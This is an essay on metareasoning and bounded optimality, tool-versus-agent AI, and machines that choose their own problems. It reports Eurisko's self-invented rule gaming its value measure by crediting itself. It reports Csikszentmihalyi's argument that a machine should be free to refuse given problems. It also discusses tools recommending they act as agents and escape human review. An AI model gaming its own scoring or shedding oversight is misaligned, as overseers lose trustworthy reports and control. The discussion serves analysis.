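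If option 3 is worth 0, the best choice for now is option 2, with an average of 1. Looking at option 1 raises the expected result to 1.25, because it might turn out to be worth 1.5. Looking only at option 2 adds nothing, because even if it turns out to be worth 0.25, it is still better than the alternatives. If option 3 is worth 1 instead, looking at option 1 still raises the expected result to 1.25, but looking at option 2 raises it to 1.375, because the machine can choose option 3 if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25. Allowing for a second look doesn't change which option the machine should look at first. The value of option 3 therefore changes which computation is better, even though the uncertain options stay the same. A machine that constantly meets new combinations of options has to make this comparison as it goes.

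The choice also depends on how finely the designer has divided up the computations. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, explains that earlier methods evaluated all the successors of a position (the positions that could follow from it) in a single computation. If a chess move allows 30 replies and the first one examined wins the program's queen, the other 29 may not matter, but a program that can only evaluate all 30 together will evaluate them anyway. Russell's method estimates the value of a position when the program has evaluated only some of its successors, and uses this estimate to decide whether to evaluate more. The program can then avoid unnecessary evaluations, although it still chooses only among computations that Russell defined.

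### Looking one step ahead

Finding the best sequence of computations is usually too hard, so most methods use a shortcut. The most common is the *myopic* rule, in which the machine evaluates each computation as if it were the last one it could perform. If no computation is worth the time it would take, the machine stops computing and acts.

Looking only one step ahead is sometimes exactly right. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post on restraining AI systems by penalizing thought, describes a machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. A player can buy as many as she likes and cash in the highest. If her best ticket is *x*, another one will improve it by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average, so she should stop when this is less than the price. At a price of 0.02, she should stop at 0.8 or higher, which takes five tickets on average. If the price falls to 0.0002, she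 should hold out for 0.98, which takes 50. Her average winnings after paying for the tickets rise from 0.8 to 0.98. Looking one ticket ahead is enough because the next ticket can only become less useful as her best one improves.

In other cases, the myopic rule fails badly. Suppose A is worth 10, and B is a plan worth 18 if two separate steps both work and nothing otherwise. Each step has an even chance of working, and checking one subtracts 0.4 from the final result. If the first check succeeds, B is worth 9 on average, which is still less than A. One check therefore can't change the decision, so a myopic machine doesn't make it. But a machine that makes the second check whenever the first succeeds will find that B works a quarter of the time. Its expected result is 12 before deductions. It makes 1.5 checks on average, for a deduction of 0.6, so it does 1.4 better than if it had chosen A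 without checking. A faster machine that followed the myopic rule would still skip the first check, because even if a check subtracted only a millionth of a point, the rule would give the first one a negative value.

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never makes a machine compute for too long, because an optimal machine would go on computing whenever a myopic one would. They also propose a *blinkered* rule, under which a machine considers any number of computations about a single action. A blinkered machine would check both steps of plan B. But suppose A is worth 8 or 12 and B is worth 6 or 9, again with equal chances. Learning about A alone can't change the decision, because even 8 is more than B's average of 7.5. Learning about B alone can't change it either, because even 9 is less than A's average of 10. Learning about both would show, a quarter of the time, that B is better,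 by 9 to 8. A blinkered machine would miss this gain, which averages only a quarter of a point.

An optimal machine may also have to compute for an unpredictable length of time. Suppose it is comparing a move that wins half its games with another that wins either a third or two thirds, and it simulates games with the second move until the wins and losses differ by two. Each pair of games has a 4 in 9 chance of producing one win and one loss, which leaves the machine where it started. In about one in 3,300 decisions, this happens with all of the first ten pairs. No number of games guarantees that the machine will have finished, though the chance that it hasn't keeps shrinking.

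### Tests on the game of Go

Hay and colleagues compared their rules in simulated decisions with 25 options whose success rates were unknown. The blinkered rule did best over a wide range of penalties on computation. The myopic rule stopped improving once the penalty became small, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

Hay and colleagues also tested a related method in Go. Go programs of the time simulated many games from the current position, and many used a method called UCT to decide which moves to simulate. UCT came from the mathematics of slot machines, which they argue is the wrong model. A gambler learns to avoid bad machines because they lose money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A simulation's value depends on whether it might change which move the program chooses. A gambler's rule also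 doesn't specify when to stop, because it is designed for play that continues indefinitely.

The researchers modified a Go program called Pachi to estimate how much each simulation would help it choose its next move. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program made its move and saved the unused simulations. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small 9 × 9 board, the modified version won 64% of its games against ordinary UCT, an advantage of about 100 Elo points. Getting the same gain from computing power alone would take about two and a half times as much of it, at the rate that Thompson and colleagues measured for Go programs, though they measured a different set of programs.

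The advantage was greatest at intermediate numbers of simulations. Stopping early led to poor moves when there were too few simulations, and saving some for later gained little when there were plenty. This broadly resembles the earlier example with ten alternatives, where selection helped most at the middle speed.

This is good evidence for R2, but it covers only part of the search. Pachi used the new method for the first move of each simulated game and ordinary UCT after that. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) likewise criticizes the underlying theory for applying only at the root of a search tree. A simulation deeper in the tree is useful if it improves the estimate of some earlier move, and its value is harder to calculate. The researchers also set the stopping threshold by experiment, so the program chose its computations but did not decide how valuable another one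 had to be to justify running it.

### The regress

Choosing a computation takes computation too. In the first example, finding out about B was worth 2.6 on the faster machine. If calculating that value had lowered the payoff by 3, the machine would have done better to choose A immediately. It could first have calculated whether this calculation was worth doing, but that would have lowered the payoff too, and so on without end.

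Choosing which computations to run can be much harder than the problem they are supposed to help solve. Suppose a machine has 30 possible computations and time for five. It could choose five in order in 17,100,720 ways, and comparing them all would take far longer than doing all 30 computations.

In practice, the machine has to use some rule that it doesn't stop to justify. Even a crude rule can save a lot of work, as the Go experiment shows. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents a program that learns its rule from experience. The value of the information from a computation lies between the computation's myopic value and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to estimate. In the example of the two-step plan, these are 0 and 2, before any deduction for the computing itself. The program learns how to combine such estimates, so it doesn't have to examine every possible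 sequence of computations before each decision.

Russell and Subramanian deal with the regress by changing what the designer tries to optimize. They say that a program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average in the situations it is likely to meet. In symbols, the best program is

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, M, E),

where *l* ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the average value of the results in the set of environments E. V already includes the time a program spends deciding what to compute. If a careful rule for choosing computations takes too long, the program containing it will score worse than one with a cruder rule, and nobody needs to ask at each step whether the choosing was worthwhile. The designer chooses the program, and the program chooses the computations.

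This standard differs from getting the right answer. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program might be guaranteed to find the best move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Designers often start with such a program and try to speed it up. According to CogSci Summaries, Russell doubted this approach because the best algorithm for an infinitely fast machine may have little to do with the best one for a real machine.

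Russell and Subramanian's figures show that the best program can depend on the machine's speed, as with the SAT solvers. One procedure takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, and another takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. The machine has to answer at a deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 5-second procedure meets the deadline half the time, for an average of 0.25, while the 7-second procedure averages only 0.21. If we double the machine's speed, the averages become 0.375 and 0.455, so the slower procedure is now the better one.

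In one simulation, a mail-sorting machine had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived. A large neural network reads more accurately than a small one but takes longer. Researchers worked out the best sequence of networks to run, so that a rough answer would be available early and a better one later if time allowed. At about six letters a minute, the sequence did 7% better than the best single network, without any extra computing power.

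An algorithm chose the mail sorter's sequence beforehand, and the machine uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives, so it does no metareasoning while it sorts. A bounded-optimal program therefore need not select its own computations in any interesting sense, and it may do better not to if the circumstances are predictable enough. A program that meets more varied problems will probably have to do some selecting. The designer doesn't have to foresee which rules will be best, though, because Russell and Subramanian also show that a machine can learn nearly optimal procedures from experience.

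The definition guarantees that a best program exists but not that anyone can find it. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess on that computer. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which. They also proposed a weaker test that is more useful here. Roughly, a program passes if running it on a machine some fixed number of times faster would make it at least as good as any rival on the original machine, however complicated the situation. The myopic program fails where plans like the two-step one are available, because it ignores them at every speed.

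Even when a system chooses its own computations, the goal remains the designer's. For Russell and Subramanian, the measure of value lies outside the machine and defines the problem the designer has to solve.

### How long a language model should reason

Language models also have to decide when to stop. Suppose a model has 100 questions to answer, of which 80 need 200 tokens of reasoning each and 20 need 5,000. If the model gives each question only the tokens it needs, it answers all 100 with 116,000 tokens. If it divides those tokens equally, each question gets 1,160 and the model answers only the 80 easy ones. To answer all 100 without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, it would have to use 5,000 tokens on each, or 500,000 in all.

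Engineers have been building this ability into neural networks for some time. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* describes a design by Alex Graves in which one of the network's outputs sets the probability that the network will continue computing, and training penalizes the time it takes. Researchers have since trained language models with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation, which weighs performance on a task against the resources used for reasoning.

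For example, suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 point for every 10,000 tokens it uses. On an easy question, another 2,000 tokens might raise its chance of being right from 98% to 99%. That adds 0.01 points on average but subtracts 0.2, so the model should stop. On a harder question, the same 2,000 tokens might raise the chance from 20% to 70%, which adds 0.5 points on average, so the model should continue. On a very hard question, they might raise it only from 1% to 2%, and the model should give up. A designer who wants the model to persist with very hard questions has to award more points for answering them correctly or reduce the penalty for using tokens.

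*When More Thinking Hurts* gives a stronger reason for good stopping rules than the theory does. In the theory, a computation can make the expected result worse only by using up time or other resources, since a machine that learns nothing useful can keep its original choice. This assumes that the machine draws the right conclusion from each computation, but the models in that study did worse when they reasoned for too long. A language model's stopping rule therefore has to allow for the model's mistakes as well as the price of tokens. Cheaper tokens can make the results worse, because a stopping rule based only on price will let the model reason for longer.

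### Tools and agents

If machines are good at choosing their own computations, it matters how much else we let them choose. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a sharp limit in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the institute, a charity that studied the dangers of superhuman AI, assumed such an AI would be an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. He thought a *tool* could be extraordinarily useful and much safer.

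Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. If the driver doesn't like it, she can change the settings or ignore the advice. In Karnofsky's terms, both a tool and an agent use the data they have to calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then executes the action, while a tool explains its calculation to the user. He thought programmers could normally separate calculating an action from executing it, and so leave out the instructions to execute it.

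Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. One was that a powerful AI would have to improve itself. He replied that a tool could take part in self-improvement that ended after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Another was that a tool would need to gather data, which might be dangerous. He replied that it could report what data it needed and why, and people could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. A third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He agreed that this might happen, but said anyone that reckless was unlikely to slow down to use the institute's theories of safe goals.

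His proposal doesn't restrict most metareasoning. A route planner can't examine every route across a continent, so it chooses which ones to follow up, and nobody approves those choices. It isn't a free-acting system by this report's definition, because the driver decides whether to go. But she can choose only among the routes it has examined, scored and displayed.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly because agents are more useful. People want to arrive more than they want good directions. Waiting for a person's approval also slows a system down, and by Amdahl's law this wait limits how much a faster computer can speed up the whole process. Even when there is time, the person may not help. Human players once improved on chess programs by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but Gwern says that from about 2007 they increasingly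 lost games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason, which bears directly on R2, is that agents will also be better at the thinking itself. He argues that the methods that let a system choose actions also let it choose what to compute and what to learn from. A network can decide which parts of a picture to look at closely and how long to work on it. During training, it can concentrate on examples that are difficult for it or request new ones. Other programs can search for better designs for the network.

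A program that can choose its own data may need far less of it. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it learns only from tests at random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 tests. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with each test, so ten tests are enough. A faster computer would hardly help the first program, because the laboratory tests cause the delay.

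Gwern gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to about professional level. Then it played against itself, reached positions that were not in the collection, and became better than any human. Gwern also points out that a collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain a successful grip, so a program that learned only from it could never learn to grip. A program that tries its best movement so far and adjusts it based on the result can gradually learn to do so.

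Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This holds on Gwern's condition that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The regress shows why the condition matters, since every extra option gives the system more to learn and think about. The best possible program may therefore be an agent even if the best one engineers can train this year is a tool. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train, but he expects them to outperform tools as computers and datasets grow.

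Another weakness in Gwern's argument is that many of his examples don't need an agent in Karnofsky's sense. A program can choose which pictures to study from a fixed collection, or how long to study them, and then report the results. Karnofsky explicitly allowed a tool a limited set of safe actions for collecting data. Gwern's evidence strongly supports letting systems choose their own computations, but only some of it, such as the robot arm, supports letting them act in the world. The melting-point program could be an agent that runs the tests itself, or a tool that displays "try 500 degrees" and waits for a technician.

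Waiting for the technician ten times slows the tool down, but it is still far better than running 2,000 random tests, so the tool keeps most of the advantage of choosing its own data. A robot arm that needed approval for every small movement would lose nearly all of that advantage.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether we should picture advanced AI as a single agent with a goal. He describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services, and Gwern summarizes him as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. By contrast, *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that training systems to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, and that companies want this because their customers do. Both views could be partly right, since a company can combine many narrow services into a product that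 acts for its customers.

A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan its owner could carry out with the resources available. These include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting anything, just because a plan with the AI in charge scores higher than one that depends on a slow and forgetful person.

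The owner could still reject a plan, and the value of computation helps to show when checking one is worthwhile. Suppose a machine's plans gain 10 points in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 500 in the other. Carrying them all out gains an average of 4.9 points per plan. A reviewer who catches every bad plan raises this to 9.9, so a review is worthwhile if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 5 points. If the reviewer catches only half the bad plans, that limit falls to 2.5. A faster machine doesn't make the reviewer any faster, and waiting for a review may lose more points because the machine could be doing more in that time. But if a bad plan would lose 50,000 points instead of 500, even a reviewer who misses half of them is worth up to 250 points per plan.

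## Machines that choose their own problems

The plans in the last example and the computations that the metareasoning programs selected all served a goal that the owner had set. Under premise D4 of the designer-limit argument, the designer also picks the question. We can test this premise by looking for machines that take up questions nobody gave them. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists argued about what would count as such a machine, after a program called BACON worked out several laws of physics from tables of numbers.

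### A law from three planets

Pat Langley developed BACON with Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version followed a few simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. If a quantity was the same in every case, the program proposed a law. Applied to the distances (*D*) and periods (*P*) of three planets, these rules produce Kepler's third law.

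| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its period, *P*, rise together, so the program divides *D* by *P*. The ratio *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies *D*²/*P* by *D*/*P* and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet. The square of the period is therefore proportional to the cube of the distance.

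A later version, BACON.3, also found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law, and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration (Langley, 1979, *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*).

In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) used these results to argue that discovery needs no special theory. They thought scientists search for laws much as people search for the solution to a puzzle. In a well-understood field, an expert recognizes the type of problem and applies a powerful method made for it. In a new field no such method exists, so even the best scientist has to use "weak methods" that assume little about the subject, such as generating candidates and testing them. They found it ironic that revolutionary science therefore resembles the work of novices.

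Planets A, B and C don't exist. As Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, BACON's designers acknowledged that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. BACON.3 could handle figures for the real planets by tolerating small errors. But when BACON.4 found the law of refraction, which relates the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, its designers had told it to examine the sines of the angles. This was most of the answer, because the law is that the ratio of the sines is constant.

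Heeffer also asks what the program would have found in the data people had at the time. For centuries, the main authority on refraction was a table by Ptolemy. For light passing from air into water, it gives a refracted angle of 8 degrees for an incoming angle of 10, then 15.5 for 20, 22.5 for 30, and so on up to 50 for 80. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. If *i* is the incoming angle in tens of degrees, the formula (33*i* − *i*²)/4 reproduces every entry. A program that looked for the simplest fit would have found this formula, which is wrong. Ptolemy or a later editor had apparently smoothed the measurements to fit an arithmetical pattern. Kepler, who used a slightly different version of the table, suspected its author of adjusting the figures.

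A faster computer could have done some of the selecting that BACON's designers did. If an astronomer had recorded 20 quantities for each planet, there would be only 190 pairs to examine, and BACON could have tried them all. It could also have tried the sine and a few dozen other functions of every angle, but it could not have decided to distrust Ptolemy's table and measure the angles again.

### The dispute over finding problems

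In *Motivation and Creativity* (1988), the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called it a "mystification" to conclude from such programs that creative thinking is only problem solving. Simon replied in the same journal, and Csikszentmihalyi answered with a short article, *Solving a Problem is Not Finding a New One*. He reprinted it in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014).

One of Csikszentmihalyi's arguments concerns a forger who copies a Rembrandt so well that nobody can tell the two paintings apart. The forger may be as skilful as Rembrandt but isn't as creative, because Rembrandt's innovations were new when he made them. Csikszentmihalyi says the same of a program that repeats Kepler's discovery. This is a fair point about credit, but it would not apply to a program that found a law nobody knew.

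Csikszentmihalyi's other objections would still apply. BACON finds regularities only because its programmers gave it the ability to do so, and only in data they selected because they already knew the regularities were there. He thought that a reasonably bright high-school student with the same information would eventually make the same discoveries, and that nobody would call the student creative. He considered formulating a problem in an original way *the unique property of scientific discovery*, though he agreed that somebody then has to solve it.

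*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment much like the one he imagined. Fourteen people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers meant. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's. This supports Simon's claim that ordinary problem solving is enough to find the law in the data. It also supports Csikszentmihalyi, because these four people did less than Kepler did. Someone had given them the right two columns of numbers and let them know there was something to find.

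Csikszentmihalyi held that a machine reproducing the conditions of real creativity would have to override its programs, turn vague concerns into problems it could solve, and be free to refuse the problems people gave it. It should even be able to "pull its plug if it feels like it." He also wanted it to rank problems by interest and importance. His example was Alexander Fleming, who examined some leftover Petri dishes and found penicillin, while thousands of equally competent investigators didn't bother to look.

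His emphasis on finding problems came partly from a study of art students he conducted with Jacob Getzels. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, some of the students treated their task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what the visual problem was. Later researchers have found a modest link between problem finding and creativity. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship*, combined forty studies and found an average correlation of 0.22. Squaring this shows that differences in problem finding account for about 5% of the differences in creativity on these measures. Tests of this kind may miss what made Fleming unusual, but they don't show that creativity depends only on finding problems.

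Simon accepted that scientists have to find problems. He and his colleagues wrote in 1981 that scientific goals are often indefinite, and asked what Darwin was looking for beyond some way of putting order into a confusing mass of facts. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argued that people find problems by the same kind of search they use to solve them. Someone gathering wildflowers on a mountain may notice gold without having looked for it, and he suggested that, in the same way, "perhaps we can answer questions we haven't asked." A person trying to solve one problem notices something unexpected, and explaining it becomes the next problem.

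Simon gave an example from his own life. In 1935, as a student in Chicago, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities there. He had learned from economics that the last dollar spent on each should bring the same return. But nobody in Milwaukee was making the decision that way, and he couldn't see how anyone could have measured the returns. His new problem was how people make decisions when they can't do what economic theory requires. He wrote that this problem had lasted him fifty-two years and that he had never needed another.

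Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had built some of this process into KEKADA, a program that simulated the research of the biochemist Hans Krebs. KEKADA predicts the result of an experiment and, if the actual result differs, looks for an explanation, so each surprise gives it a new question. Simon thought a similar program might discover his own problem in Milwaukee, but he admitted that he and Kulkarni hadn't worked out what rules it would need and that he was "waving [his] hands."

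His account explains how one problem can lead to another, and nothing in it requires a human mind. It explains less well where the first problem comes from. Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds because they were relevant to his professor's research. Human researchers often start with someone else's question too, so this limitation isn't specific to machines, but it still leaves part of D4 unanswered. Surprise also isn't enough to decide which problem to pursue, since a biochemist might get a hundred unexpected results in a year, most of them caused by dirty glassware.

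Simon had also been candid about the limits of Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program he and two colleagues developed in the 1950s. In a passage quoted by the design researcher Yu-Tung Liu (1996), the three claimed that the program had "some power of problem selection." Working backwards from a theorem, it could conjecture others that would help to prove it and then try to prove those. Liu notes that they still relied on programmers to provide the significant problems. He proposes dividing creative work into finding a problem, finding suitable rules for attacking it and finding a solution, and he credits BACON with only the last. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) similarly calls solving a specified problem the "easy problem" and places most of Simon and Langley's work in that category.

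### AM and Eurisko

A program that ranked problems by interest already existed when this dispute began. Douglas Lenat wrote the program, AM, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford University in 1976. He gave it about a hundred basic concepts from the mathematics of sets, but not the concept of a number, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing and exploring concepts. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or changing a definition that almost nothing satisfied, and had no set theorem to prove. Each task had a numerical priority, based on how interesting the concept was and on the reasons for doing the task. AM worked on the top task for a time that depended on its priority. The work usually suggested further tasks, and a task moved up the list if AM found a second reason to do it.

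One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had defined the divisors of a number, this rule led it to numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes, such as 4, 9 and 25. AM then conjectured that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The first is a basic theorem of arithmetic, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture, which no one had proved. AM proved neither, because it only tested conjectures on examples.

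The same rule led it to numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat had not known that mathematicians studied these, although the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had written about them in 1915. This is much better evidence against D4 than anything BACON did. Lenat wanted a program that would find interesting mathematics, but he couldn't have picked this question himself.

But the further AM got from its first concepts, the more often its new ones were pointless. Lenat first attributed this to its rules, which he had written for sets and which were less suitable for numbers. He therefore wrote Eurisko, which could change its own rules of thumb by the same methods it used on other concepts. He tried it on several subjects, including a war game called *Traveller*, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. With Eurisko's help, he won the American championship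 in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko's runs suggested a fleet of many slow, heavily armed ships, which his opponents at first found ridiculous. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither would have won alone.

Eurisko also showed how a measure of interest can go wrong. It rated its rules partly by the value of the discoveries they had contributed to. One rule it had invented soon rose almost to the top. Lenat found that the rule looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors.

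In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation of AM's success. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and it invented new concepts largely by making small changes to these programs. For example, Lisp can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and that the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the check on the first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, and this change took AM from lists to numbers.

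Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a useful mathematical program often produces another useful one. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM depended on this closeness, and that it stopped making discoveries when its definitions grew longer and small changes to them rarely produced anything meaningful. In other subjects, where Lisp programs were a less natural fit, the method did badly from the start. The designer's most important contribution was the choice of notation, which Lenat made without realizing how much it mattered.

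This also affects how much speed helps. Suppose one in ten changes to a short definition gives something worth studying, so 1,000 changes give about 100 such results. If only one in 10,000 changes to a long definition is worth studying, 1,000 changes will probably give nothing. A machine 1,000 times faster could try a million changes and would again find about 100, but it would have to pick them out from nearly a million useless ones. AM could not judge interest well enough to do that. A new notation that made the long definitions short would have helped more than a faster machine.

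Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna complained in 1984 that Lenat's published account of AM did not match what the program actually did, which makes it harder to tell how much the rules contributed. Whatever the answer, the main difficulty is that Lenat chose a starting point only a few steps away from prime numbers, even though he didn't choose them as a topic.

### Systems that set their own tasks

AM used rules that Lenat had written for mathematics to determine what was interesting. In *PowerPlay* (2013), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the more general standard that a system should learn the simplest thing it cannot yet do.

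PowerPlay starts with a problem solver that may be able to do nothing. It then searches through pairs made up of a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts the first pair for which the old solver fails at the new task, while the changed solver succeeds at it and still succeeds at every task learned before. PowerPlay then repeats the search from the changed solver. It tries pairs in an order similar to that of universal search, so it tends to find pairs that are short to describe and quick to check. Doing an old task in less time or with less memory can also count as a new task.

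The third condition stops the solver from forgetting, but checking it takes a lot of computing. Even if every change worked the first time, learning 1,000 tasks would require 499,500 repeat tests of old ones. Schmidhuber suggests designing the solver so that most changes affect only a few tasks, since only those need testing again. He and two colleagues later tried the method with a small neural network, which built up a set of skills and often reused old ones to learn new tasks.

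Nobody picks the individual tasks in PowerPlay, so D4 is false of it in any ordinary sense. But most of the simplest unsolved tasks aren't worth much to anyone. A solver that can add 2 and 3 might next learn to add 2 and 4, and there is no guarantee that it will reach medical problems in any useful amount of time. Like novelty search, PowerPlay avoids repeating itself, but it needs some restriction on the tasks to make what it learns useful. Schmidhuber allows for this by letting people insert their own tasks.

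*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the general idea but applies it to skills that people want. It uses one language model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees two of these and has to supply the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that would give a certain output, or writing a program that fits several examples.

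The model receives one reward for solving a task and another for proposing it. The reward for proposing is zero if the model solves the task in all of several attempts or in none of them, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves in seven earns 0.125. So the model learns to propose tasks that it can barely solve, and as it improves, it has to propose harder ones.

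Training began with a single program that returns its input. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in code rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. The gain in mathematics is more impressive because all the training tasks were about code. The model's average over both kinds of test was slightly higher than that of comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

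The title *Absolute Zero* refers to the amount of outside data used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written text and code, so its sense of what a programming task looks like came from people. The verifier also came from outside the model. Python runs the program and shows whether an answer is right. The method works because of this check, but the check also limits which problems the model can choose. The model can propose any number of questions about what a program does, but it can't propose to find out whether a drug is safe, because running Python won't answer that.

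In all these systems, the designer chooses a standard for questions instead of the questions themselves. AM gave priority to concepts with certain signs of mathematical interest, PowerPlay searches for the simplest task it can't yet do, and the reward in *Absolute Zero* favours tasks that are difficult but possible. The last two standards measure how much a task helps the learner. They wouldn't have helped Fleming choose which dish to examine, because a good learning exercise is seldom a question whose answer matters to other people.

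### Who chose the problems in 2026

AI systems have since become much better at solving research problems, but solving problems is a different ability from choosing them. Some of the most impressive recent work is on questions that people posed long ago.

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. In September 2026, Epoch AI had a set of 68 Erdős problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics for testing AI. Erdős chose these problems because he thought they were worth asking, and Epoch chose them because it thought they would make a good test. An AI that solved all 68 would have shown great ability, but it would have chosen only its methods.

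The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are a less clear case. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which has been central to the study of prime numbers since 1859, and one about the Hodge conjecture, which dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Mathematicians had chosen at least these topics before AI existed. A proof doesn't show whether a person assigned the problem or the model found it while working on another, which would be the kind of problem finding that Simon described. A good sign of such problem finding would be a new question that mathematicians then wanted to pursue.

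Research in AI has fewer famous open problems and depends more on judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else works on their question. Still, the agents did poorly at the smaller choices left to them, such as which findings to build a paper on, even though people had already chosen the questions.

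Two earlier experiments tested the choice of research ideas more directly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 researchers write or review ideas for research on language models. The reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from an AI, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto then recruited 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly selected idea. After reviewers had seen the results, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which scored higher on several measures. Today's models are much stronger than the one in these experiments, so the gap may have narrowed. The AI also worked only within broad topics that Si and his colleagues had set for both sides.

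OpenAI made the same distinction between solving problems and choosing them in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026. The company announced an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities." OpenAI was describing its own work, but the admission is believable because the company would have had reason to claim more.

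D4 is therefore still mostly true of the research that people take seriously. It describes how laboratories work, and a laboratory could change that tomorrow by letting an AI pick the next project. The evidence suggests that until recently an AI would have picked badly, but not that picking well requires something a machine can't have.

### Wolfram on where goals come from

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argues in *AI & the Future of Civilization* (2016), a conversation published by Edge, that people will go on choosing the problems because machines can automate the pursuit of a goal, but the goal has to come from us. He believes that many natural processes, including the weather, perform computations as sophisticated as those in a brain, so sophisticated computation alone can't be what gives people their purposes. He thinks these come from the details of our biology,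 culture and personal histories.

Wolfram's favourite programs illustrate this. Each runs on a row of cells that are either black or white. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule assigns a result to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. If the rule also depends on the next neighbour on each side, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A computer can run all 256 rules in a moment. Some produce stripes and others produce very complex patterns, but nothing in the list shows which rules are more worth running. Rule 30 was always among the 256, but it became useful when a person with a purpose picked it out. Wolfram noticed that it produces a column of cells that looks random, and his company used it to generate random numbers.

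Wolfram's view is a stronger version of D4, because it would apply even to a machine far more capable than its designer. It also fits the example of the laptop with unlimited speed, which could print every theorem but not identify which ones mattered.

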